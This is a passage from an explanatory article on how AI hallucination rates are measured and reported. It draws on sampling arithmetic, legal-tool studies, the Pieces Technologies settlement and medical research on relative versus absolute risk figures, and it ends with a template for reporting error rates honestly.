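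The size of the test determines whether chance could explain the change. With 500 items per model, the original figures would give an interval of 44% to 79% for the reduction, so chance might account for the higher figure. With 5,000 items, the interval would be 60% to 70%, so something other than chance must account for it. Readers can't tell which test size is closer to the real one. Reuel and Hardy, the Stanford researchers, complained to Fortune that the system card "doesn't even include the number of test items".

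OpenAI does publish 95% confidence intervals for some of the jailbreak tests in the same system card. In the text on hallucinations, it doesn't say how many conversations it tested.

Reporting the best result from several reasoning settings, as OpenAI did in its launch post, also tends to understate the error rate. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 4% at each of five settings, and the company tests each setting on a different set of 300 questions. The lowest of the five results would average about 2.7% by chance. A company can avoid this by choosing the setting first, then measuring its error rate on new questions.

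Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that scores often shift in the final days before a launch. He wants companies that revise a score to report what changed about the test. OpenAI has done this elsewhere. On 22 September it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores and added a dated note to the system card saying it had misconfigured the earlier test.

### What a report should disclose

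A reader needs these details to check a published rate or reduction:

| Detail | What the reader can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| The number of answers and errors for each model | Calculate intervals for both rates and for the reduction |
| Whether the models answered the same questions, and how many each alone got wrong | Make a paired comparison |
| For claim-level rates, how many answers the claims came from | Judge whether the interval is too narrow |
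| How many runs or settings the company tried, and how it chose which to report | Allow for a lucky result |
| The share of errors the grader catches and the share of good answers it flags, for each model | Estimate the true rates |
| How many answers people checked, and how they chose them | Judge how far to trust the grader's error rates |
| Whether the published rates already include a correction for grader error | Avoid correcting them twice |
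| The model version, the test date and the reason for any revision | Tell a better model from a changed test |

A company already has most of this information when it publishes a rate. But measuring the grader's error rates takes extra work, especially when the model makes few errors. If 2% of answers contain an error, a random sample of 300 will include only about six of them, which is too few to estimate what share of errors the grader catches. The checkers need to include extra answers that are likely to be wrong, and the report should say that they did.

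Error counts such as "12 errors in 300 answers, down from 24 in 300" let a reader work out the baseline, the remaining rate and the sampling error, and they are barely longer than "50% fewer errors".

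## What it takes to say that a model rarely hallucinates

Anyone who writes that a model rarely hallucinates should have five things:

1. a threshold, such as fewer than 1 wrong answer in 100
2. a definition of an error
3. a test that resembles the use they are describing
4. enough checked answers to tell a low rate from a lucky result
5. a remaining rate below the threshold, including the top of its confidence interval

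Suppose a library wants to say that its chatbot rarely gets the opening hours wrong. It sets the threshold for "rarely" at 1 in 100 answers and counts any time that differs from the official timetable as an error. Staff check 1,000 real answers from last month and find three errors. The rate is 0.3%, with a confidence interval that extends to 0.9%, so the library can make the claim. A second library finds no errors in 100 answers, but by the rule of three its true rate could be as high as 3%, so it needs to check more answers first.

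The burden of proof is on whoever claims that a model rarely hallucinates, because a lack of evidence of frequent errors may just mean that nobody has looked for them. A sceptic only has to show that one of the five things is missing, not that the model often hallucinates.

No test can establish that a model never hallucinates. Even after a thousand correct answers, the next one could contain an error, and a single error would disprove the claim.

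### How rare is rare enough

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does, how likely someone is to catch it in time, and how many answers the model gives. Suppose a model gets 1 answer in 200 wrong. The volumes and catch rates here are invented:

| Use | Answers a day | Wrong answers a day | Errors caught in time | Errors that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film trivia for one fan | 10 | 0.05 | None | One every 20 days |
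| Drug doses in a hospital | 400 | 2 | 90% | One every 5 days |
| A general service for the public | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 2,500 a day |

The film fan might lose a bet every few weeks, so it would be fair to tell them that the model is rarely wrong. The hospital would be giving a patient the wrong dose every five days, so it shouldn't describe the errors as rare, and it probably shouldn't use the model for dosing.

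The public service is harder to judge, because "rarely" could be fair in the user's guide but badly misleading in the company's safety plan. A customer who asks two questions a day gets a wrong answer about once every 100 days and might reasonably call that rare. But the company has 2,500 uncaught errors a day, and if 1 in 1,000 of them is dangerous, two or three people a day are at risk.

An organisation can calculate a threshold from the number of uncaught errors it is willing to accept:

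**highest acceptable rate = acceptable uncaught errors ÷ (number of answers × share of errors that nobody catches)**

The hospital asks the model for 146,000 doses a year. If it will accept one uncaught error a year and its pharmacists miss 10% of errors, the highest acceptable error rate is 1 in 14,600, or about 0.007%. That is 73 times stricter than 1 in 200. If the pharmacists missed only 1% of errors, the acceptable rate would rise to 1 in 1,460. But they may check less carefully if they hear that the model is rarely wrong, which would lower the acceptable rate again.

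### A rate below 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries and notes for hospital staff. *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, by the law firm Manatt, quotes a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000" from the company's advertising. Healthcare Dive also reports a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. The two figures are equal, so a hospital would need to know how "critical" differs from "severe" to tell whether Pieces had measured two things or one.

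The Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company on 18 September 2024 (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*). The state alleged that the figure was "likely inaccurate" and that the company may have violated Texas consumer protection law, according to another law firm's account, Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. At least four Texas hospitals had used the software.

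The five-year agreement requires Pieces either to disclose clearly in its advertising what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces denies any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it "has accurately set forth its hallucination rate" and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. It also said the agreement was not a financial settlement. The agreement therefore doesn't settle whether the advertised rate was right.

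The more useful question for a reader is what it would take to prove such a rate. By the rule of three, even a perfect result needs about 300,000 checked summaries. If the checkers find an error or two, they need more:

| Severe errors found | Summaries to check before the upper limit falls to 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | About 300,000 |
| 1 | About 474,000 |
| 2 | About 630,000 |

At five minutes each, checking 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. If the reviewers missed a fifth of the severe errors, they would have to check 375,000 summaries.

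Pieces had enough summaries for a test of this size. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million. At a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, about 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination. But the advertised rate doesn't show how many summaries anyone checked, or whether it counts errors before or after hospital staff corrected them.

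A company can easily understate its rate of severe errors in good faith. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 summaries, ten times what the company advertises. A reviewer who checked 1,000 summaries would have a 90% chance of finding no severe errors, and one who checked 10,000 would still have a 37% chance.

The company could support such a claim with fewer checks if it has a second system that checks each summary. Reviewers could first read 3,000 unchecked drafts. If they found no severe errors, the model's own rate would be at most about 1 in 1,000. They could then plant 300 severe errors in other drafts. If the checking system caught all of them, it would miss at most about 1%. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 100,000, with about 3,300 checks instead of 300,000. This estimate could be too low, because planted errors may be easier to catch than the model's real ones.

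### "Hallucination-free" legal research

In 2023 and 2024, companies that sell legal research tools made even stronger claims. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval-augmented generation reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools in *Hallucination-Free?*. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick questions afterwards that made the tools look bad. Of these, 80 were general research questions, some from bar exams; 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law; 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion; and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal expertise graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who hadn't seen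 the first grades, marked a sample of 48 and agreed on 85% of them.

The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. For example, the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but an answer that said so and cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, would be a hallucination. The study counted an answer as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source.

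| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers (derived) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | About 20% | 62% | About 17% | About 46% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a search tool, so "reduces hallucinations" was true, but they weren't "hallucination-free", at least by this definition. The test was small, but sampling error can't account for all the hallucinations, since the 95% interval for Lexis+ AI's rate runs from about 12% to 23%.

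Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so the gap between the two tools' claim-level rates might be smaller.

### What the vendors said

LexisNexis argued that the researchers had used a broad definition of hallucination. Jeffrey Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told LawSites (*Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024) that the important word in the company's slogan was "linked". A linked citation opens a document, and a missing link means that LexisNexis could not validate the citation. He added that the company's own analysis had found a much lower hallucination rate, and that the test took place before an upgrade in late April 2024.

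The narrow promise has some value, because lawyers first got into trouble over invented cases. But it doesn't rule out wrong answers that cite real cases. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who doesn't exist, the tool replied with a real case that a different judge had decided. They point out that a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in reply to every question and still be "hallucination-free" in this sense.

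The Thomson Reuters quotation is also narrower in context. The executive, Mike Dahn, went on to say that the company didn't often see "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". So he was probably talking about invented cases and statutes, although many people who read "nearly zero" would assume it covered any false statement about the law.

Thomson Reuters also objected that the first version of the study had tested the wrong product. The company explained in its *AI on Trial* that Ask Practical Law AI searches its practical guides and was never meant for researching cases and statutes. The complaint was fair for that product, but the researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times and the company had refused. When it later gave them access, the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

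Thomson Reuters then cited its own tests, in which the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. This is a respectable design, and the questions may have been closer to what customers ask. But about 1 answer in 10 still had some fault, so the company's own figure doesn't support a claim that the tool is rarely wrong.

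Neither side's figure is the rate of hallucination in everyday use. Magesh and colleagues deliberately asked challenging questions and state that they weren't estimating how often lawyers encounter hallucinations. Hard questions are a reasonable way to test a claim of "hallucination-free", since one failure refutes it, but they can't establish that a third of a typical Westlaw user's answers were wrong.

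*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reads too much into the study in a different way. It summarises the study as finding "fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses", but many of the hallucinations involved real cases that a tool had misread. For example, Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision as support for the opposite of what the court had decided.

### Real cases, wrong descriptions

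The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with this kind of error in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026). A lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel to draft two briefs and hadn't properly checked them. Every case that the court questioned was real, but three quotations weren't in any of the sources. The main brief also said that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld that sentence. The court said that citing real authorities "does not absolve" the lawyer. It removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

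A link to a real case would not have prevented any of this. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should check whether the cited authority supports each important claim, given the date and jurisdiction. This takes longer than checking whether a case exists, but it is closer to what a lawyer needs to know.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, someone cited a real authority for something it didn't support. These counts show that the problem persists, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI and contained no errors.

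Demir also tested how models behave when the right authority is missing. Each question gave a passage from a court opinion and several possible descriptions of what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 questions, Demir had replaced the correct description with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six language models chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of these questions. Most were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, and the questions were designed to mislead, so stronger models might do much better. Still, the result suggests that giving a model a list of real cases can encourage it to pick one.

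### Later tests of legal tools

A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), was more favourable to AI. Law firms contributed its 200 research questions, which were typical of private practice. When they gave an answer, three legal tools and ChatGPT scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and all four beat a group of lawyers who worked without AI. Doing better than lawyers may well make a tool worth using, but "more accurate than a lawyer" is still a comparison, like "better than the old model", and a score of about 80% leaves plenty of room for errors.

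The test doesn't settle the argument about LexisNexis and Westlaw either. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were absent. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, so the published results could overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested survey tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis on 1,647 yes/no questions about unemployment insurance law in US states. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored about 50%.

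The two tools made very different mistakes. Westlaw's tool wrongly reported that a law existed 596 times, or in 36% of all answers. The LexisNexis tool did so 97 times, or in 6%, but it missed most of the laws that did exist. If only invented laws counted as hallucinations, the LexisNexis tool would have hallucinated about one-sixth as often, though its accuracy was only six percentage points higher.

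The scores may understate both tools' accuracy. The answer key came from government lawyers, who had missed some laws. When the researchers corrected the key for their own tool, its measured accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They didn't make the same corrections for the commercial tools.

Thomson Reuters has since tested its product again. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test in which experienced attorneys reviewed 50 complex tasks. The realistic tasks are a strength, but 50 is too few to show that errors are rare. Even if none of the 50 had an error, the true error rate could be close to 6%.

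### What US advertising rules require

US advertising law also makes the company responsible for supporting its claims. The Federal Trade Commission's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* states that an advertiser needs a reasonable basis, consisting of "competent and reliable evidence", for any objective claim about a product. For claims about health benefits or safety, the evidence must be scientific. The advertiser must have the evidence when it makes the claim, so a company can't advertise a low hallucination rate first and test it later.

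The rule covers what an advertisement implies as well as what it states. According to FTC training slides, advertisers are responsible for every reasonable interpretation of a claim. If reasonable lawyers take "hallucination-free linked citations" to mean that a tool describes the cited cases correctly, proof that the links work is probably not enough. A company could reduce the risk of that interpretation by saying plainly that the links lead to real documents but the tool's descriptions of them may be wrong.

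"Rarely hallucinates" is vaguer than "fewer than 1 in 100,000", but a company selling a hospital product would have a poor defence if it argued that the phrase isn't an objective claim, because buyers are likely to rely on it. The FTC requires competent evidence but doesn't set a fixed number of answers to check, so the right number depends on the rate the company claims.

### Where low rates exist

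Some published results are low enough to support "rarely" for a particular task. With a threshold of 1 in 50, or 2%, the results look like this:

| Measure | Rate | Below 1 in 50? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries with unsupported statements, mostly short documents, best models on Vectara's original test | About 1% | Yes |
| The same for GPT-5 on Vectara's newer and longer documents | More than 10% | No |
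| False claims in GPT-5.5's answers about politics and current events | 0.85% of claims | Yes |
| GPT-5.5's answers with a false claim, in the same test | 8.9% of answers | No |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers with an error, with web search | 6.1% | No |
| Lexis+ AI's answers to hard legal questions in 2024 | 17% | No |

It is reasonable to say that the best models rarely add unsupported statements to summaries of short documents, and that few of GPT-5.5's individual claims about current events are false. The second statement needs some caution because GPT-5.5 was part of the grader. Neither result would justify saying "rarely" to a hospital whose threshold was 1 in 14,600.

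A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which has a 4% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, may well have given wrong answers to fewer than 2% of all the questions. If so, a writer could fairly say that the model rarely gives a wrong answer on this test, as long as they also say how often it gives a right one.

The evidence is weaker for whole answers in everyday use. GPT-5.2's rate dates from December 2025, and newer models probably hallucinate less, but OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't give a rate for everyday use to compare with a threshold. The legal results don't support "rarely" either, because they are too high or measure something other than hallucinations.

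An organisation can measure the hallucination rate for its own task without waiting for someone to publish one. Two people might need only a few days to check 300 real answers. If they find no errors, that is just enough to support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 100. If they find one or two, the model may still be good enough, but they will have to check several hundred more answers.

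## How readers understand relative figures and words such as "rarely"

Accurate descriptions of the same hallucination rate can leave readers with very different beliefs. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have spent decades comparing ways to describe risks. Experiments on AI are newer and cover slightly different questions.

### Relative and absolute reductions in medicine

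The main review is *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (Akl and colleagues, 2011), published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. It covers 35 studies with 83 comparisons, in which health professionals or members of the public read the same information in different formats. For example, a drug that lowers the risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5% can be described as cutting the risk by 50% or by 5 percentage points.

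The review gives the differences between formats in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. A positive number means a higher score for the relative format:

| Outcome | Relative compared with absolute | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well people understood the benefit | 0.02 | −0.39 to 0.43 |
| How large the benefit seemed | 0.41 | 0.03 to 0.79 |
| How persuasive it was | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.81 |

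If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.66 means the average reader of the relative figure was more persuaded than about 75% of those who read the absolute one. The relative format had no clear effect on understanding, but the interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction.

Health professionals were as susceptible as everyone else. Akl and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality, partly because the studies measured substitutes for the outcomes that matter. No study involved policymakers or measured what people went on to do.

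Individual studies make the effect more concrete. The first result below comes from Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues in Scientific American Mind (2009). *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites the others.

| Response | After reading the relative figure | After reading the absolute figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danish GPs would recommend the drug | 91% | 63% |
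| Patients would choose the medicine | 57% | 15% |
| Doctors agree that the drug is effective | 94% | 68% |
| Patients agree that the drug is effective | 90% | 67% |

Most such studies use hypothetical scenarios, but Farmer and colleagues used a real news story. In March 2019, some visitors to the BBC News website read that people who ate more than two portions of mushrooms a week were 50% less likely to have mild cognitive impairment. Others read that about 9 in 100 people who ate that much had a diagnosis, compared with 19 in 100 of those who ate less than one portion. The analysis covered 1,093 readers who completed a survey afterwards.

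Some of the readers who had seen only the 50% figure had to estimate the two absolute risks. Their median guesses were 17 and 9 in 100, very close to the true values, but individual guesses varied widely, with median errors of 11 and 6 percentage points. Among readers who had seen the absolute risks and had to recall them, the median error was zero. This difference is unsurprising, since remembering a number is easier than guessing one, but news readers also have to guess when a story leaves out the baseline.

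Readers in this experiment rated both versions about equally for interest and ease of understanding, which may reassure any journalists who worry that absolute figures make a story dull or confusing. However, about 80% of these readers had a degree, and all of them had chosen to take a survey, so other readers might find the figures harder to understand.

Mixing relative and absolute figures can be worse than using either one consistently. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a leaflet on hormone replacement therapy that said the treatment protected women against colorectal cancer "by up to more than 50 percent" but might increase breast cancer by 0.6%, or six in 1,000. The 50% was a relative figure that amounted to fewer than six cases in 1,000. The treatment therefore caused more cancers than it prevented, but 60 of 80 women who read the leaflet concluded the opposite.

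An AI company could make the same mistake by announcing that its new model makes 50% fewer errors and declines only 3% more questions. If the error rate fell from 4% to 2% and the 3% is in percentage points, users would get two fewer wrong answers and three more refusals per 100 questions. That might still be a good trade, but the announcement makes it look much more one-sided than it is.

### The 1995 pill scare

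In October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills, a newer type, doubled the risk of blood clots in the legs or lungs. The warning went out in 190,000 letters to doctors, pharmacists and public health directors, and in an emergency announcement to the media.

According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, about 1 in 7,000 women who took the older, second-generation pills had a clot, compared with 2 in 7,000 who took the newer ones. The risk had doubled, but the increase was only 1 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill. The following year, England and Wales had an estimated 13,000 additional abortions, about as many additional births, and some 800 more conceptions among girls under 16.

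Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, in *Risk Communication*, cite an estimate that the abortions cost the National Health Service an extra £46 million. They also compare the pills with the alternatives:

| Group | Women with a clot, per 20,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Not taking the pill | 2 |
| Taking a second-generation pill | 3 |
| Taking a third-generation pill | 6 |
| Pregnant | 12 |

A woman who switched to an older pill would have lowered her risk by 3 in 20,000. If she stopped taking the pill and became pregnant, her risk would have doubled from 6 to 12 in 20,000.

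Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that absolute figures could have prevented the panic. This is plausible, but the episode can't prove it, because no comparison group of women received the same warning with absolute figures. An emergency announcement about blood clots might have frightened people however the committee worded it.

The pill scare also differs from most hallucination claims because a relative figure made a small harm seem large, while "halves hallucinations" is more likely to make people feel too safe. In both cases, readers lack the baseline they need to judge the size of the change.

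### What "rare" means to readers

European drug labels define a "rare" side effect as one that affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people (0.01% to 0.1%). Most people take the word to mean a much higher frequency. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of laypeople and counted "rare" and "rarely" as the same term. The average estimate of what the term means ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and the combined average was 10%, which is 100 times the top of the European range.

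The mismatch also appears when people are given a number and choose a word for it. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, only 24% of participants described 1 in 4,000 as "rare", while 34% called it "uncommon". For 1 in 200, which is officially "uncommon", the most popular choice was "common".

Replacing the word with a number helps considerably. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes an experiment with 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Some read a word for the risk of a side effect, and others read a number:

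| Word | Official meaning | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

Reading numbers lowered patients' estimates by more than three quarters but didn't make the estimates accurate. Patients who read the number for a "rare" side effect still put the risk at 2.1% on average, at least 21 times the actual risk, although a few very high guesses could have raised the average. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), a review of ten trials, also found that people thought risks were higher when they read words instead of numbers.

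In another experiment, with 187 participants, frequencies improved people's estimates for only two of four side effects. These experiments compared words with numbers, so they are weaker evidence about a sentence that has both. Readers do seem to want numbers, since most people preferred them, alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 samples in which researchers asked.

The estimates also depend on how researchers ask. In one study in Andreadis and colleagues' review, women chose from frequencies ranging from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and 58% chose 1 in 10,000 for "rare". People asked to write down a percentage may not think of numbers below 1.

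The medical evidence suggests that many readers would take "rarely hallucinates" to mean a rate closer to 1 in 10 than to "almost never". For example, 8.9% of GPT-5.5's answers about current events contained a false claim, which those readers would call rare. If a writer used "rarely" for a rate of 1 in 1,000, they would think the model was much less reliable than it was.

But side effects are a special case, because patients read "rare" in a list of possible harms. A customer who reads "rarely" in an advertisement might take it as reassurance. Even a customer who would say, if asked, that "rarely" means about 10% might not check answers as carefully as that rate requires.

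### How people respond to an AI's stated accuracy

People who learn how accurate an AI system is adjust their reliance on it, but often by less than the figures justify. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) cites earlier research in which telling people that a system was accurate increased their reliance on it up to a point, but less than seeing it make correct recommendations did.

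In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed once, three times or five times. Participants then saw a summary with the percentage of errors and bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

The average bid was 27 cents after a 10% error rate, 24 cents after 30% and 21 cents after 50%. Someone who expected the same success rate on the new diagrams, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have doubted that they could match the results they had seen. Still, a fivefold rise in the error rate lowered the average bid by 6 cents, or less than a quarter, when this calculation implies a fall of 20 cents.

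People can also rely too little on an accurate system. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Participants got 37.0% of the questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as before, they would have done much better by always copying it. Judging by its statistics, the study probably had only about 27 participants.

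A flattering description can affect people even after they have used a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 people to one of six GPT or Claude models. An introductory page gave a model's name and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of the participants, the page described a better model than the one they were using, and for another third, a worse one.

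Before using the model, the group given the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for the group given the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close. The quality of the work depended on the real model, not the description.

The description did affect how people worked on one task, inventing funny acronyms. Submissions from people who saw the flattering description were about twice as similar to the model's wording, which suggests that these people edited its output less. The effect did not appear when the task was to write a message to an employer. The scores on the page measured general ability, so a low hallucination rate might not have the same effect.

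### Confidence labels and warnings

Some products label individual answers with a confidence level instead of reporting an overall error rate. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 5,151 US adults who use AI at least monthly. Each person saw one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Some answers had a label showing high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%".

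People rated the accuracy of high-confidence (85%) answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence (30%) answers at 3.62, a small difference given the gap in confidence. Learning whether the answer was right mattered far more than which kind of confidence indicator they had seen. Trust fell especially sharply when a wrong answer had come with high confidence.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the AI had double-checked its answer. Readers could misunderstand "a 5% hallucination rate" in similar ways if the report doesn't say what the 5% is a share of.

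General warnings don't seem to change behaviour much. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and found that these warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising. In one study, they helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

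*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers.

Experiencing hallucinations doesn't always reduce trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said their trust hadn't changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% significantly. Some of the 49% may already have expected errors, so their unchanged trust isn't necessarily a mistake.

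### Does the medical evidence apply to AI?

None of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review compares a relative reduction in AI errors with the absolute rates, and no other experiment seems to do so. The claim that "50% fewer hallucinations" makes a model seem better than "down from 4% to 2%" is therefore an inference from medicine.

The inference is reasonable, because the effect in medicine appears among both doctors and patients, and the arithmetic is the same for any kind of error. The effect could even be larger for AI. The BBC's readers probably had some idea of how common memory problems are in later life, which would explain why their median guesses were so accurate, but many people know much less about how often last year's chatbot was wrong.

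People who use AI regularly can compare a claim with their own experience. In a survey of 1,000 US users, Warren and colleagues found that 81% recalled getting inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past 30 days. A relative figure may impress those users less, although they can only remember the errors they noticed.

The medical studies also measured whether people would take a drug or thought it worked. Deciding whether to trust a model is a similar judgement, but deciding whether to check an answer also depends on other things, such as how long the check takes. The evidence that relative figures make a product more appealing is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make people careless about checking answers.

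### The case for relative figures

Relative figures are useful for choosing between two systems. If two chatbots cost the same and are otherwise equally good, a buyer should pick the one that makes half as many errors, whether the rates are 40% and 20% or 2% and 1%. A firm that has measured its own error rate can also apply a reported reduction to it. If its current chatbot gets 8% of customers' questions wrong, a 50% reduction would leave 4%, even if the vendor's test had a different baseline.

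This works only if the reduction carries over to the firm's questions. In medicine, *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* cites evidence that relative effects are, on average, more consistent than absolute ones. Reductions in hallucinations have varied a lot between test sets, so there is less reason to assume that they carry over for AI. If the better chatbot costs more, the buyer also needs the absolute rates to work out how many errors the extra money would prevent.

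Absolute figures can also make real progress look trivial. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* describes an experiment in which GPs imagined being a 55-year-old woman who could take medication for ten years. The same benefit was described in different ways, and 68% said they would take the medication when it was described as halving the risk of cardiovascular death, compared with 18% when it was described as raising the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%.

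Both groups could have been right, because the decision depends on how much someone minds taking a drug for ten years. But the second wording would describe progress poorly to a company whose chatbot answers a million questions a day. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy would prevent 10,000 wrong answers daily. The GPs might have been more impressed by "from 2% to 1%", which is also absolute but shows more clearly that the risk has halved.

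Some officials have defended relative figures for public information. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Gigerenzer recalls that Karl Lauterbach, then an adviser to Germany's health minister, said the ministry's job was to inform the general public and that doctors should give individual women the absolute risks. Gigerenzer considers the distinction arbitrary. It makes some sense for a government that wants to reduce total deaths, but members of the public use the information to make their own decisions.

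Absolute figures don't guarantee understanding either. In *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, 4% of patients would lose several teeth without treatment. Treatment would prevent a quarter of these cases, or half if it included antibiotics, so it would help one or two patients in 100. Most dentists misunderstood the benefit whether they saw it as a percentage reduction or in absolute numbers, though slightly more got it right with absolute numbers. Many of those who saw the percentages thought treatment would save 25 or 50 patients in 100.

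Giving the rates with and without treatment seems to work better than giving only the difference or the relative reduction. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* cites a review in which people who saw both rates judged the benefit more accurately than people who saw a relative reduction, in studies that also provided the baseline risk. The equivalent for a chatbot is to give the old and new error rates on the same test. A buyer can see from "4% to 2%" that errors have halved, and someone deciding whether to check an answer can see that 1 in 50 answers is still wrong.

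## Writing the finding

A sentence about a hallucination result should give the old and new error rates on the same test and make clear what kind of test it was. It is easiest to write a full version with every detail first, then cut it to fit an abstract, a news story or a headline, because a writer who starts from "halves hallucinations" has to notice what is missing.

### The full version

The full version takes three sentences:

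**In [tester]'s test on [questions], [new system and its settings] made [kind of error] in [new rate] of [claims, answers or questions], compared with [baseline rate] for [old system], a relative reduction of [reduction]. It declined [share] of the questions, compared with [share] for [old system]. [How the test differs from ordinary use.]**

OpenAI's results for two of its small models on SimpleQA are enough to fill every slot:

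> In OpenAI's test on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers, gpt-5-thinking-mini without web access answered 26% of the questions wrongly, compared with 75% for o4-mini, a relative reduction of 65%. It declined to answer 52%, compared with 1% for o4-mini. People who use the model with web search will probably get fewer wrong answers, especially to easier questions.

Writers often leave out how many questions a model declined to answer, and many test results don't include that number. OpenAI looked at how popular leaderboards score models and found only one test, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Without the second sentence of the example, readers would probably assume that the newer model knows more, even though it answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

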